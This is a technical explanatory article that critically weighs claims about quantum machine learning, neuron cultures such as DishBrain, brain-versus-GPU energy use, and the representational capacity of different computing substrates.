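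$$S \gtrsim \frac{Q_C}{Q^2}$$

For Grover's search, Q_C is about N and Q is about √N, so the right-hand side is about 1 and the argument gives no memory advantage. The argument gives one only when the gap between Q and Q_C is more than quadratic. Zhao and colleagues use the Forrelation problem, which has the largest gap possible, and show that a machine able to classify data in general could also solve it.

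The advantage disappears once a classical machine has enough memory to store the whole dataset. Such a machine can simulate the small quantum computer with little extra memory. The team says that classical programs with this much memory have running times comparable to the quantum computer's and may be faster in practice, because ordinary logic gates are faster than quantum ones.

### Film reviews and blood cells

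Zhao and colleagues also estimated the saving on real data. They used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells, newsgroup posts and a set of chemical compounds. They didn't run or simulate the 60-qubit circuits. Since the quantum algorithm provably converges to the exact solution, they computed that solution on ordinary computers and counted the logical qubits that the quantum version would need. For classification, the count is

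$$2\lceil\log_2(N+2D)\rceil + \lceil\log_2(s+1)\rceil + 4$$

where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 word features and s = 20,000 (round numbers for illustration), this comes to 36 + 15 + 4 = 55 logical qubits. Doubling both the reviews and the words adds only two or three more.

The reported reductions are four orders of magnitude against streaming algorithms, which also process one item at a time, and six against algorithms that store all the data. These ratios compare one logical qubit with one stored number. In ordinary memory, at four bytes per number, the saving is small:

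| Classical rival | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming, minimum for three of the datasets | more than 10,000 | more than 40 kilobytes |
| Streaming, at 10,000 times 60 | 600,000 | 2.4 megabytes |
| Storing all the data, at a million times 60 | 60 million | 240 megabytes |

Any phone could store the largest of these. The quantum total also excludes error correction. Under the surface-code estimate above, the machine would contain about 53,000 physical qubits, which is more than the low estimate of 10,000 numbers for the streaming algorithm it is compared with.

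The comparison favors the quantum computer more as the data grows. For a trillion items with a trillion features, of which at most 1,000 are non-zero in any row or column, the formula gives 98 logical qubits, while a streaming algorithm that stores one number per feature needs 4 terabytes. However, that is about the capacity of an ordinary disk drive, and a single pass through the data would take 11.6 days at one microsecond per item.

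Zhao and colleagues say that a simple version of the final measurement could require about 100 million passes over the data when the signal is weak. With 50,000 reviews at a microsecond each, classifying one review would then take 58 days. The classical streaming programs came within 2% of their final accuracy in tens of passes. The team warns that such worst-case estimates may be far too pessimistic, since a rough measurement can still give the right label. It limits its claims on real data to memory.

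### Replies to the result

Hagar calls the mathematics rigorous and says the result would be significant if it survives scrutiny, but he describes it as "a memory compression, not a speedup" for a machine nobody can build yet. He quotes a clause in which the team sets aside an "exponential runtime overhead". Elsewhere the team says the running time is roughly proportional to N. Both can be true because N is exponential in the number of qubits.

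The newsletter article *Quantum advantage on classical data* (2026) also treats the work as a real contribution, but notes that the method still has to beat the practical shortcuts engineers use and run on actual hardware. The comparison with these shortcuts could matter soon. Zhao and colleagues tried two streaming algorithms that adapt to the data. These raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes but still needed thousands of stored numbers to match the quantum result. They left dataset-specific methods for future work.

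Tomašev and colleagues are more enthusiastic, though McClean is an author of both papers. They imagine a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits that would sit next to a language model and record everything that passes through it. There would be limits on which questions the module could answer and how often. They say the need to read in all the data may remain a barrier to practical use.

*Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post by the team behind the proof, says 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made of every atom in the observable universe, but this would take datasets and processing times on the same scale. It also says the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. The proof covers linear classifiers and similar methods, and does not show that a quantum computer could write text or reason with less memory.

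### Training a neural network

Wolf and colleagues (November 2026) examined a more ambitious proposal from 2024, in which Junyu Liu and colleagues argued that a quantum computer could train some neural networks in a time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Their method turns many training steps into one huge system of linear equations. Training updates may contain nonlinear terms such as u², so the method treats u² and u³ as new variables with their own equations and drops higher powers. A network with 1,000 weights then has about a billion variables at every training step.

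Wolf and colleagues estimated the size at which a quantum computer would overtake an ordinary processor on 100 training steps. Their most favourable case with a fixed number of non-zero weights assumes that only 100 weights in the trained network differ from zero:

| What the comparison includes | Weights at crossover | Running time at crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations only | about 10³ | about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
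| Also loading and readout | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The whole training process | about 10²¹ | more than 10²⁰ seconds |

Across the scenarios, the estimated crossover for the whole process is above 10²⁰ weights and 10¹⁹ seconds, or more than 300 billion years. Readout causes much of the increase. Recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about 100³/0.01² = 10 billion runs. If a tenth of all the weights are non-zero, there is no crossover when readout is included.

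The last row also includes calculating the gradient classically, which takes work proportional to the number of weights. Ordinary training calculates the gradient 100 times and the quantum method does so once, so the gain cannot exceed about a factor of 100, even far beyond the crossover. A network with 10²¹ weights, of which only 100 are non-zero, would effectively be a small model.

The paper calls its estimate of the solver's computation conservative because it is based on an older, slower algorithm than the one Liu's team proposed. With the paper's settings, the newer algorithm could be about 400,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors. But the paper also assumes a classical processor that performs only a billion operations per second, and a B200's peak is about two million times higher. These two corrections roughly cancel. The paper also assumes that a quantum gate takes 10 nanoseconds,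 which it calls optimistic, and that preparing the special states these gates need takes no resources. More realistic values would push the crossover higher.

These numbers apply to one method, and a better algorithm could change them. The estimate also assumes that errors decay during training, which requires a smoothly curved loss that typical neural networks don't have. For now, there is no good reason to expect quantum computers to make training large models cheaper.

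### Learning from quantum data

The prospects are better when the data are quantum from the start, such as states produced by a physics experiment, because they don't have to be loaded from ordinary memory. In May 2026, Danaci and colleagues studied such a case in a simulation with up to 22 qubits and extrapolated the results to between 30 and 40. The study is sometimes mistaken for a hardware experiment.

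In their task, each quantum state hides a function in the signs of its amplitudes, as in step 2 of the two-qubit example. The learner must decide whether two related inputs have the same sign. A quantum learner learns from training examples which pairs matter, then makes each pair interfere before measuring. Without noise, it needs one copy of a new state. The competing learner must choose its measurements before it knows which pairs matter, then process the results on a classical computer with unlimited computing power.

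Noise hurts both learners, but often hurts the rival more. With 30 qubits and a 10% rate of one common kind of noise, the rival would need at least a year of measurements, at one per microsecond, to come within one percentage point of the quantum learner's accuracy. For other kinds of noise, the same gap appears at about 40 qubits and lower noise rates. On the weakest of the three modelled devices, the quantum learner sometimes saved only hours and sometimes had no advantage.

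Danaci and colleagues call the task contrived. The result is useful evidence that some advantages can survive without error correction, and such methods might eventually help in physics or chemistry. It has little bearing on language models, which train on text. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers will first bring AI a real benefit indirectly, by producing accurate chemical data on which ordinary AI models can train.

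### Energy use

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues estimated energy use, and a saving in memory or steps is no substitute for an energy estimate. The first of a quantum computer's three large overheads is cooling. Superconducting qubits like Google's work at around 0.02 kelvin, and even an ideal refrigerator at room temperature needs about 300/0.02 = 15,000 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. Real refrigerators need more. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom qubits don't need refrigeration to such low temperatures, but they do need lasers and vacuum equipment.

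Control electronics come next, since every physical qubit needs precisely timed signals. Error correction increases the number of qubits to control and requires a decoder that can process measurements as fast as the machine produces them. At distance 21, each logical qubit produces 440 measurement results per round. At one round per microsecond, 60 logical qubits produce about 26 billion bits per second. The decoder would receive 40 kilobytes, the amount of memory that the quantum classifier saves, every 12 microseconds.

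At the assumed power of 25 kilowatts, classifying one film review would use about 35 megawatt-hours if it took 58 days. In Wolf and colleagues' easiest comparison, the quantum computer would run for 10⁹ seconds and use about 7 gigawatt-hours. The classical computer in that comparison would need about 10¹⁸ operations. A B200 could do them in about seven minutes with 0.12 kilowatt-hours at its peak speed, or in about 12 hours with 12 kilowatt-hours at 1% of its peak, which is more plausible for this kind of calculation.

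A quantum computer could still save energy on a problem where its speed advantage is enormous, because it would run for only a short time. Simulating molecules may be such a problem. There is no known quantum speed-up of that kind for generating text.

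## Living neurons and the brain's energy use

The human brain uses very little energy for what it does, although the size of its advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Writers on biological computing often merge this claim with another, that neurons grown in a dish are efficient computers. The brain's efficiency is weak evidence for the second claim, because cultured neurons are the same type of cell but lack the brain's organisation, senses and years of development.

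In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of computing with cultured neurons, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) motivate the field by comparing the brain's 20 watts with the 29.6 megawatts of the supercomputer El Capitan. They put El Capitan at 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and the brain at about 10¹⁸, which would mean the brain uses about 850,000 times less energy per operation. But nobody has measured a brain's operations. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known, but concede that their exact efficiency may remain unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of an arithmetic operation.

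The ratio of a computer's power to the brain's also depends on the choice of computer. Supercomputer ratings use 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need. At their rated speed and power, 444 of Nvidia's B200 chips would perform 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second on 444 kilowatts. That is 22,000 times the brain's power, so switching to AI chips shrinks the ratio almost fortyfold.

### Energy per synaptic event

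A less arbitrary unit is the synaptic event, one spike arriving at one synapse. Common estimates give the human brain 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives one spike per second, then

$$E_{\text{event}} = \frac{20\ \text{J/s}}{(10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{15})\times 1\ \text{/s}} = 0.2\ \text{to}\ 0.02\ \text{pJ}$$

The table uses a firing rate of one spike per second, but the actual rate is uncertain. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. At 4 spikes per second, the range falls to 0.005–0.05 picojoules.

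| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Synaptic event, 10¹⁵ synapses | 0.02 pJ |
| Synaptic event, 10¹⁴ synapses | 0.2 pJ |
| MAC on a B200, nameplate | 0.89 pJ |
| MAC on a B200, measured while running Qwen 3 32B in conversation | 4.7 pJ |
| Spike at one synapse of Intel's Loihi 2, from a simulator | 23 pJ |

The brain figure covers the whole organ, so the measured GPU figure is the better comparison. Using that figure, a synaptic event takes 24 to 240 times less energy than a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC).

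The average attributes all of the brain's energy use to its synapses, including the energy used for resting voltages, repairs and the cells that support neurons. Researchers disagree about how this energy is actually divided. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* attributes 80% of the brain's energy use to synapses. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that spikes use less energy than in the standard estimates, while recycling the packets of transmitter at synapses may use more. The division doesn't change the total, so it hardly affects the average.

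A bigger problem is that a synaptic event isn't equivalent to a MAC, so the ratio could be too high or too low. The event is simpler in that a spike only adds a weight of limited precision. But it can also change the synapse's strength, and a single neuron may do more with its inputs than add them up.

Much of the brain's energy advantage probably comes from keeping each weight at the synapse that uses it. A GPU system that stored 10¹⁴ weights at one byte each and read every weight once per second would use 10.5 kilowatts for the reads alone, at the 105 picojoules per byte measured on an Nvidia A100. Communication within the brain still takes energy, though. Katti and colleagues cite an energy budget in which the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, including 1.67 watts for communication and only 0.05 for computation.

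### Comparing whole tasks

Comparing energy use per task avoids having to define an operation. Chung and colleagues found that a reasoning model's response took 4,625 joules of GPU energy on average, enough to run a 20-watt brain for almost four minutes. An ordinary chat response took 184 joules, enough for about nine seconds.

The GPU figure leaves out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building, which would raise the equivalent to between seven and eleven minutes. It also leaves out the energy used to train the model, manufacture the chips, and produce any wrong answers that someone has to discard.

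The brain figure leaves out at least as much. A body at rest uses several times the power of its brain, and growing its food takes more energy. A person also needs about twenty years of development and education before they can answer a graduate-level science question, and their brain uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in that time. Training a model takes far more energy, but its operators can spread that energy over billions of responses.

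If a human expert took an hour over one of these questions, the brain would use 72,000 joules at 20 watts, nearly 16 times the GPU energy of an average response. GPUs may therefore already use less energy than people on questions that a model answers well. This comparison slightly overstates the energy the brain spends on the question, because the same 20 watts also runs the body and supports continued learning. The brain's energy advantage is easier to defend for tasks that models still do badly.

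### What the brain proves about cheap intelligence

Many people infer from the 20-watt figure that engineers should be able to build a general intelligence that runs on the same power. They reason that the brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so general intelligence at 20 watts must be physically possible.

The first step is sound if "cheap" means using little power while running. It doesn't show that such a system is easy to create. Development takes decades, and the design took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

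Digital silicon might be able to match the brain's energy efficiency, but estimates of its limit differ widely. Ho and colleagues' limit works out at a minimum of about 0.4 femtojoules per 4-bit MAC, 50 to 500 times less than a synaptic event in the table. Katti and colleagues put the minimum at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which would leave silicon level with the brain at best. The higher estimate is closer to present practice, so there may be plenty of room for improvement, but it's hard to be confident about how much of it a real machine could use.

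The argument is weak in its final step, from what is possible to what can be built. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can work this efficiently, but not which of the brain's features are responsible. It stores weights locally, keeps most neurons silent, packs its wiring into three dimensions and runs slowly. Loihi 2 copies the first two features but still uses over a hundred times as much energy per event as the brain. Slowness is especially hard to copy because a brain can leave trillions of synapses idle most of the time, while a chipmaker has to recover the cost of every square millimetre.

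Chiel and colleagues recommend studying features that AI mostly ignores, such as short-term changes in synapses and the processing inside a neuron's branches. This is a reasonable research bet, but the argument from the brain gives no particular reason to prefer spiking, photonic or living-cell hardware to better GPUs.

### How a culture becomes part of a computer

The Melbourne company Cortical Labs and its academic partners developed DishBrain, the best-known system of this kind. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes its methods.

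The team took cells from the cortex of mouse embryos and placed about 800,000 on each chip. These cultures were ready after about 10 days. For human cultures, the team started with stem cells made by reprogramming skin cells. Blocking two signalling pathways turned the stem cells into cortical neurons in about a month, and roughly a million went onto each chip. These cultures took about 80 days to be ready. Another method, which switches on a gene called NGN2, produced active human neurons in two to four weeks.

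The cells grow in a warm nutrient liquid on an array of electrodes. Without any input, they send out branches, connect with one another and begin to fire in synchronised bursts. Someone has to replace the liquid regularly, or a pump has to supply nutrients and remove waste.

The system described in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) records from 1,024 channels 20,000 times per second. Software counts a spike when the signal exceeds the background noise by six standard deviations, and the system can respond with an electrical pulse about 5 milliseconds later.

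*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes two main ways to compute with such a culture. In reservoir computing, researchers leave the tissue's connections alone and train an ordinary program to interpret its activity. In closed-loop learning, which DishBrain uses, the culture's activity affects what stimulation it receives next, and the tissue itself is supposed to change.

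### DishBrain plays Pong

The task was a one-player version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. Eight electrodes delivered the ball's position. The active electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance. The software counted spikes in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up when one set was more active and down when the other was.

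After a hit, the culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation at 100 pulses per second. After a miss, it received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. This feedback scheme followed from the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should shift towards activity that produces hits.

The main experiment had five groups:

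| What controlled the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 |
| Nutrient liquid without cells | 80 |
| Living cultures that received no information about the ball | 42 |
| Random noise generated in software | 38 |

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, rose significantly only in the two groups of neurons that played the game. In the last 15 minutes, both groups did better than all three controls.

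The reported t statistics were 6.15 for mouse neurons and 10.44 for human neurons. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives standardised improvements (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) of about 0.6 and 0.9. Those are moderate to large effects, though they don't mean the cultures played well.

The p-value for human neurons, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, comes from a paired test that assumes all 138 sessions are independent. The sessions came from only 11 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are probably not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The human cultures also started below the cell-free and software controls, which made it easier for them to improve. Results on other measures were mixed. In the final 15 minutes, the rate at which mouse neurons missed the first ball was not significantly lower than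 the cell-free control's, and human neurons had more long rallies than the software noise control but not more than the other controls.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, is better evidence that feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses, some received silence, and for others the ball bounced back after a miss. All received the ball's position, but only the first group improved significantly. Kagan and colleagues interpret this as support for the free energy principle. They also mention a more ordinary possibility, that regular bursts stabilise the connections while random stimulation disrupts them.

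The team found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each session.

### Objections and the authors' reply

The paper concluded that a layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to that claim in a letter with 30 signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, and called the scientific community's negative reaction legitimate.

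Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They said they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They denied overselling the work, acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier research the critics named, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

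The definition is clear enough but so broad that it would cover many simple organisms and possibly some machines. Most readers take the word to mean having feelings, which the experiment didn't test for. Whether such tissue could have moral status is a separate question.

The NESS (2022), a sceptical blog, called Pong essentially a metaphor for patterns of stimulation, since the same signals could represent many other things. The same is true of any computer playing Pong. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), said the study was robustly conducted and its results were unsurprising. She described what the cells did as simple circuit responses, which seems about right.

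Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-rich gel to a similar game. Electric fields marked the ball's position and pulled ions towards it. The ions drifted back slowly, so the gel kept a trace of where the ball had been. Software placed the paddle where it estimated the ion concentration was highest. The gel's performance improved over 21 runs of about an hour each, even though it contained no cells.

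So getting better at Pong is not enough to show intelligence, or even that neurons are involved. The gel showed memory, but its paddle followed the place where the ions collected, which corresponded directly to the ball's position. In DishBrain's task, the motor regions had no such built-in link to the ball, and the cultures improved significantly only with feedback about hits and misses, which shows at least some adaptation to consequences.

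### Are cultures faster learners than software?

Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that neuron cultures learn from fewer examples than software does. A culture played about 70 rallies in 20 minutes, so the team gave 70 rallies to three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a neural network by trial and error. After equal practice, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than all three algorithms. All three overtook the cultures when given tens of thousands of rallies.

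The comparison with deep reinforcement learning favours the cultures in ways that have little to do with biology. Deep reinforcement learning is slow at first because it is built for much harder problems. One version in the study received only the changes in the ball's and paddle's coordinates between two frames, so it had information about their movement but not their positions, and it had no hidden layers to compensate.

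A much simpler program is a better baseline. A program that moves the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below plays nearly perfectly if the paddle is fast enough. That rule has to be known in advance, but a program that tried moving towards the ball and away from it, and kept whichever scored more hits, would learn the rule in a few rallies. Learning from few examples is impressive only when the learner starts with little help, and it isn't clear how much the choice of electrodes and feedback helps a culture.

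The paper also says that biological systems use orders of magnitude less power than the computers used for machine learning, but it reports no energy measurements for either. The algorithms ran on an ordinary quad-core Intel Core i5 processor.

### Organoids and newer experiments

Brainoware, which a group at Indiana University described in 2023, is a reservoir computer. The researchers converted recordings of spoken vowels into electrical pulses, applied them to a human brain organoid, and trained ordinary software to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. After two days of training, the system identified the correct speaker out of eight about 78% of the time. That is far above the 12.5% expected by chance, but some of the accuracy comes from the software. Measuring what the tissue adds would require training the same software directly on the audio.

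In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (2024), Robbins and colleagues tested mouse organoids on cart-pole, a control problem in which a controller keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. When the pole fell, the system could stimulate selected neurons as a training signal. For most organoids, signals chosen by a reinforcement-learning program led to better balancing than random signals or none.

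This is a more convincing sign of learning than improvement alone, because random stimulation serves as a control. Still, a conventional program did the training, and cart-pole is an easy problem for software. A program can solve it with four weights, one each for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and random guessing usually finds working values fairly quickly.

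The newest studies are more carefully controlled. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) reports a game in which agreement between the culture's output and the target actions rose over time. When the team replayed the game on nutrient liquid without cells, agreement stayed flat at about 0.10, far below chance, so the electronics alone couldn't do the task. Shuffling the map from recorded activity to actions removed the upward trend, which suggests that the pattern of activity mattered as well as its amount.

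Most of the learning involved a single action, moving forward, and the shuffling test used only the best recordings. In the lowest-performing group, agreement started at about 0.21, above the cell-free level, but fell over time. Selecting recordings by performance can exaggerate a trend, so the average culture may learn less than the headline result suggests. Other research addresses classification, including *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), which examines how best to deliver the inputs.

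### Tissue power and system power

Two companies now give outside researchers access to living neurons. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a neuron-based computer with built-in life support, and also rents access over the internet. The Swiss company FinalSpark offers remote access to organoids of about 10,000 neurons each through its Neuroplatform. Schottlender and colleagues call the arrival of such platforms a crucial catalyst, because few computing groups have a laboratory that can keep neurons alive.

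The tissue itself uses very little power. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by its 86 billion neurons gives 0.23 nanowatts per neuron. (Katti and colleagues' figure of 2 nanowatts per neuron can't be right for the whole brain, since 86 billion neurons would then use 172 watts.) A culture of 800,000 neurons would use about 0.19 milliwatts, if cells in a dish use as much power as cells in a brain.

Cortical Labs says a rack of 30 CL1 machines draws 850 to 1,000 watts. That is about 30 watts per machine, including life support, or roughly 150,000 times the power its neurons use. A single CL1 draws more power than a human brain but has about 100,000 times fewer neurons.

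FinalSpark advertises living processors that use a million times less power than digital ones. That figure is close to the ratio between the power used by the largest supercomputers and by a brain, and it can't be a like-for-like comparison of FinalSpark's Neuroplatform with a chip doing the same job. Sixteen of the platform's organoids would use about 40 microwatts at the brain's average rate, a tiny fraction of the power any incubator needs.

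Ordinary software plays Pong far better than the neuron culture and uses less power, even if the comparison ignores the culture's life support. Suppose the rule that follows the ball takes 20 instructions per update and runs 100 times per second. At 100 picojoules per instruction, a plausible figure for a low-power microcontroller, those instructions use 0.2 microwatts, about a thousandth of the power used by the culture's cells alone.

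The power used for life support need not grow in proportion to the number of neurons. If a 30-watt system could sustain a billion cells instead of 800,000, the overhead per neuron would fall by a factor of 1,250, and the tissue itself would still use only about a quarter of a watt. But cells in the middle of a large organoid are hard to supply with oxygen. The larger system would also be an improvement only if a billion neurons could learn something that 800,000 can't.

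## What each kind of hardware can represent

People who argue for new hardware often cite its "representational depth". The phrase can mean three separate properties, and hardware that does very well on one can do badly on another. Expression is the range of functions a system can compute. Storage is the number of distinguishable states it can hold and read out. Depth is the number of nonlinear steps it can chain before noise or loss destroys the signal.

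### Which functions a system can express

Ordinary neural networks are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) matches the function to within that margin across the whole range. The universal approximation theorem doesn't limit how many units the network needs or guarantee that training will find the weights.

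Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, reports the same result for spiking neurons that encode each number in the timing of a single spike. An incoming spike makes the neuron's potential rise gradually, so each input shifts the firing time in proportion to its weight. The firing time then encodes a weighted sum of the inputs. *Fast Sigmoidal Networks via Spiking Neurons* extends the result to noisy neurons.

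The gradual rise is essential. With rectangular pulses, which switch fully on and off, no network of spiking neurons can check whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃ for real-valued inputs, regardless of its size or running time. An ordinary network of threshold units can do this with three units.

Spiking neurons are much better at some other tasks. Suppose a neuron has to fire if any two of its n input numbers are equal. Each number sets the arrival time of one spike, each spike briefly raises the potential by 1, and the threshold is 1.5. For the inputs 3, 7 and 5, the spikes arrive separately and the potential never exceeds 1. For 3, 7 and 3, two spikes arrive together, the potential reaches 2, and the neuron fires. Maass proved that a network of sigmoidal units (units with a smooth, S-shaped response) needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units to do the same task. Two spikes are rarely enough to fire a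 real neuron, so he also analysed a version that takes six. To match such a neuron with 10,000 synapses, a sigmoidal network would still need at least 1,663 hidden units.

This is an advantage in the number of units, but a narrow one. The task suits a device that detects coincidences, and the lower bound applies to sigmoidal networks, not to computers in general. An ordinary program can sort 10,000 numbers and compare adjacent ones in roughly 130,000 steps.

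### What the simulation argument settles

A digital computer can simulate all four substrates. Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip, is already digital. A photonic core outputs a matrix product plus noise, so a program can compute the product and add random noise. Neuroscientists simulate neurons by solving equations for the voltage in each small piece of the cell. A program can simulate a quantum computer by tracking every amplitude. So none of these substrates can compute a function that a digital computer with enough time and memory cannot.

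Simulating a quantum system on a classical computer may take far too much memory. The memory needed doubles with each qubit, so 100 qubits would take about 10³¹ bytes. Every known general method takes time or memory that grows exponentially, though some quantum circuits have structure that makes them easy to simulate, and nobody has proved that a fast general method is impossible.

Because real analog hardware is noisy, its continuous values give it no computational power beyond that of a digital computer. In theory, a noise-free analog network could hold infinitely many digits in a single voltage and compute things no ordinary computer can. But Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A digital computer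 with fixed memory is also a finite automaton.

The simulation argument establishes almost nothing about efficiency. Imitating a system may take vastly more energy than running it, as it probably would for a large quantum computer. It may also take much less than a detailed simulation would, because reproducing what a system computes doesn't require reproducing its physics. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate a simulated neuron, and the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. In practice, imitating a particular trained culture would also require measuring its synapses, which nobody can do.

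### How many states it can store and read out

The largest gap between what a system contains and what anyone can read from it is in quantum computers, where n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes but yield at most n bits. Holevo's bound gives the exact limit. Suppose a sender picks message i with probability pᵢ and prepares the qubits in state ρᵢ. The information I that any measurement gives about the message satisfies

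$$I \le S(\rho) - \sum_i p_i S(\rho_i) \le n\ \text{bits}$$

where ρ is the average of the states and S is the quantum version of entropy, which is at most n bits for n qubits.

A single qubit shows why the extra amplitudes don't help. Suppose the sender encodes three equally likely messages as the amplitude pairs (1, 0), (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2). These states differ but overlap, so no measurement can always tell them apart. The best measurement identifies the message two times in three. An ordinary bit does equally well if the sender uses 0 for the first message and 1 for both of the others. The receiver then always identifies the first message correctly and has to guess between the other two, which is right half the time on average.

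The bound limits what comes out at the end, but the machine can still process the amplitudes before anyone measures them. The memory advantage proved by Zhao and colleagues is compatible with the bound because each run uses the amplitudes to answer one short question.

In an analog device, noise sets the number of distinguishable states. Suppose a memristive device has a conductance between 0 and 20 microsiemens, and repeated readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 microsiemens. If neighbouring levels are six standard deviations apart, a reading lands nearer to the wrong level about 0.3% of the time. The range fits 14 levels at that spacing of 1.5 microsiemens, which gives log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits. Halving the noise gives 27 levels, or 4.8 bits. A better way to reach high precision is to use several devices together, like the digits of a number. Two 14-level devices have 196 joint states,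 or 7.6 bits.

Real devices vary widely in how many levels they can hold. *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors integrated on CMOS* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reported 2,048 levels, or 11 bits, in a single device. That took careful tuning, and drifting devices in a large array would probably hold fewer levels each.

The best-known estimate of how much information a synapse can store comes from microscopy. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that connected the same two cells. The synapses in each pair had received the same signals and were nearly the same size. From the small differences in size, the team estimated that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

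| Unit | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Digital memory cell | usually 1 | design |
| Photonic ring weight | up to about 9 | laboratory experiments |
| Memristive device | up to 11 | laboratory experiment |
| Synapse | about 4.7 | inferred from size |
| Qubit | at most 1 | mathematical proof |

At 4.7 bits each, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would hold between 59 and 590 terabytes. That is roughly 400 to 4,000 times as much as a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, but even the upper figure would fit on about 150 four-terabyte disk drives. The estimate assumes that a synapse's size reflects its strength and that neurons can use such small differences. It may also miss information held elsewhere in the cell. Electrodes on a culture record spikes rather than synaptic strengths, so they can read out very little of what the tissue stores.

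### A limit for any physical system with a fixed number of sensors

Almost anything, not just living tissue, can serve as the reservoir in reservoir computing, because training adjusts only the weights in a sum of measured values. Fischer and colleagues mention a reservoir made from a bucket of water. Having 10²⁶ molecules does not necessarily mean that the bucket has an enormous capacity to compute.

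Dambre and colleagues proved otherwise in 2012 in *Information Processing Capacity of Dynamical Systems*. Take a target y that depends on present and past inputs, such as "the input two steps ago" or "the product of the last two inputs". The system's capacity for that target is

$$C(y) = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest mean squared error of a weighted sum}}{\text{variance of } y}$$

A capacity of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means none. *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) states that the capacities for a complete set of mutually uncorrelated targets cannot add up to more than the number of the reservoir's state variables. If only some of these variables are observed, only those count, so a bucket with ten sensors has a total capacity of at most 10.

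A system with one sensor shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the inputs u are independent random numbers with variance 1, and the sensor reads

$$x_t = \frac{u_t + u_{t-1}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The best estimates of the current and previous inputs from this reading each have a capacity of 1/2, for a total of 1, the maximum for one sensor. A one-sensor system that reproduced the current input perfectly would have no capacity left for the previous one. Noise lowers the total, as *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (2026) explains. If this sensor adds noise with the same variance as the signal, both capacities fall to 1/4.

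A culture recorded through 1,024 channels has a capacity of at most 1,024 by this measure, whether it contains 800,000 neurons or a billion. Using earlier readings as well raises the limit, because each one counts as another variable. The limit is looser for quantum reservoirs, because n qubits have 4ⁿ − 1 independent measurable quantities, about a million for ten qubits. But estimating the average of each quantity takes many runs, and too few runs leave noise that lowers the total capacity. *Dynamical phase transitions in quantum reservoir computing* (2021) found that total capacity was close to the maximum when the system mixed its inputs thoroughly, and lowest when disorder kept them localised.

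The total doesn't measure useful work, though. A delay line that stores the last 100 inputs reaches a capacity of 100 without any nonlinear computation. *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis* uses the measure to study how systems trade memory against nonlinearity. The bound applies only to fixed systems with a linear readout. A deep network that trains its inner layers does more with the same number of units, because training adjusts the functions they compute.

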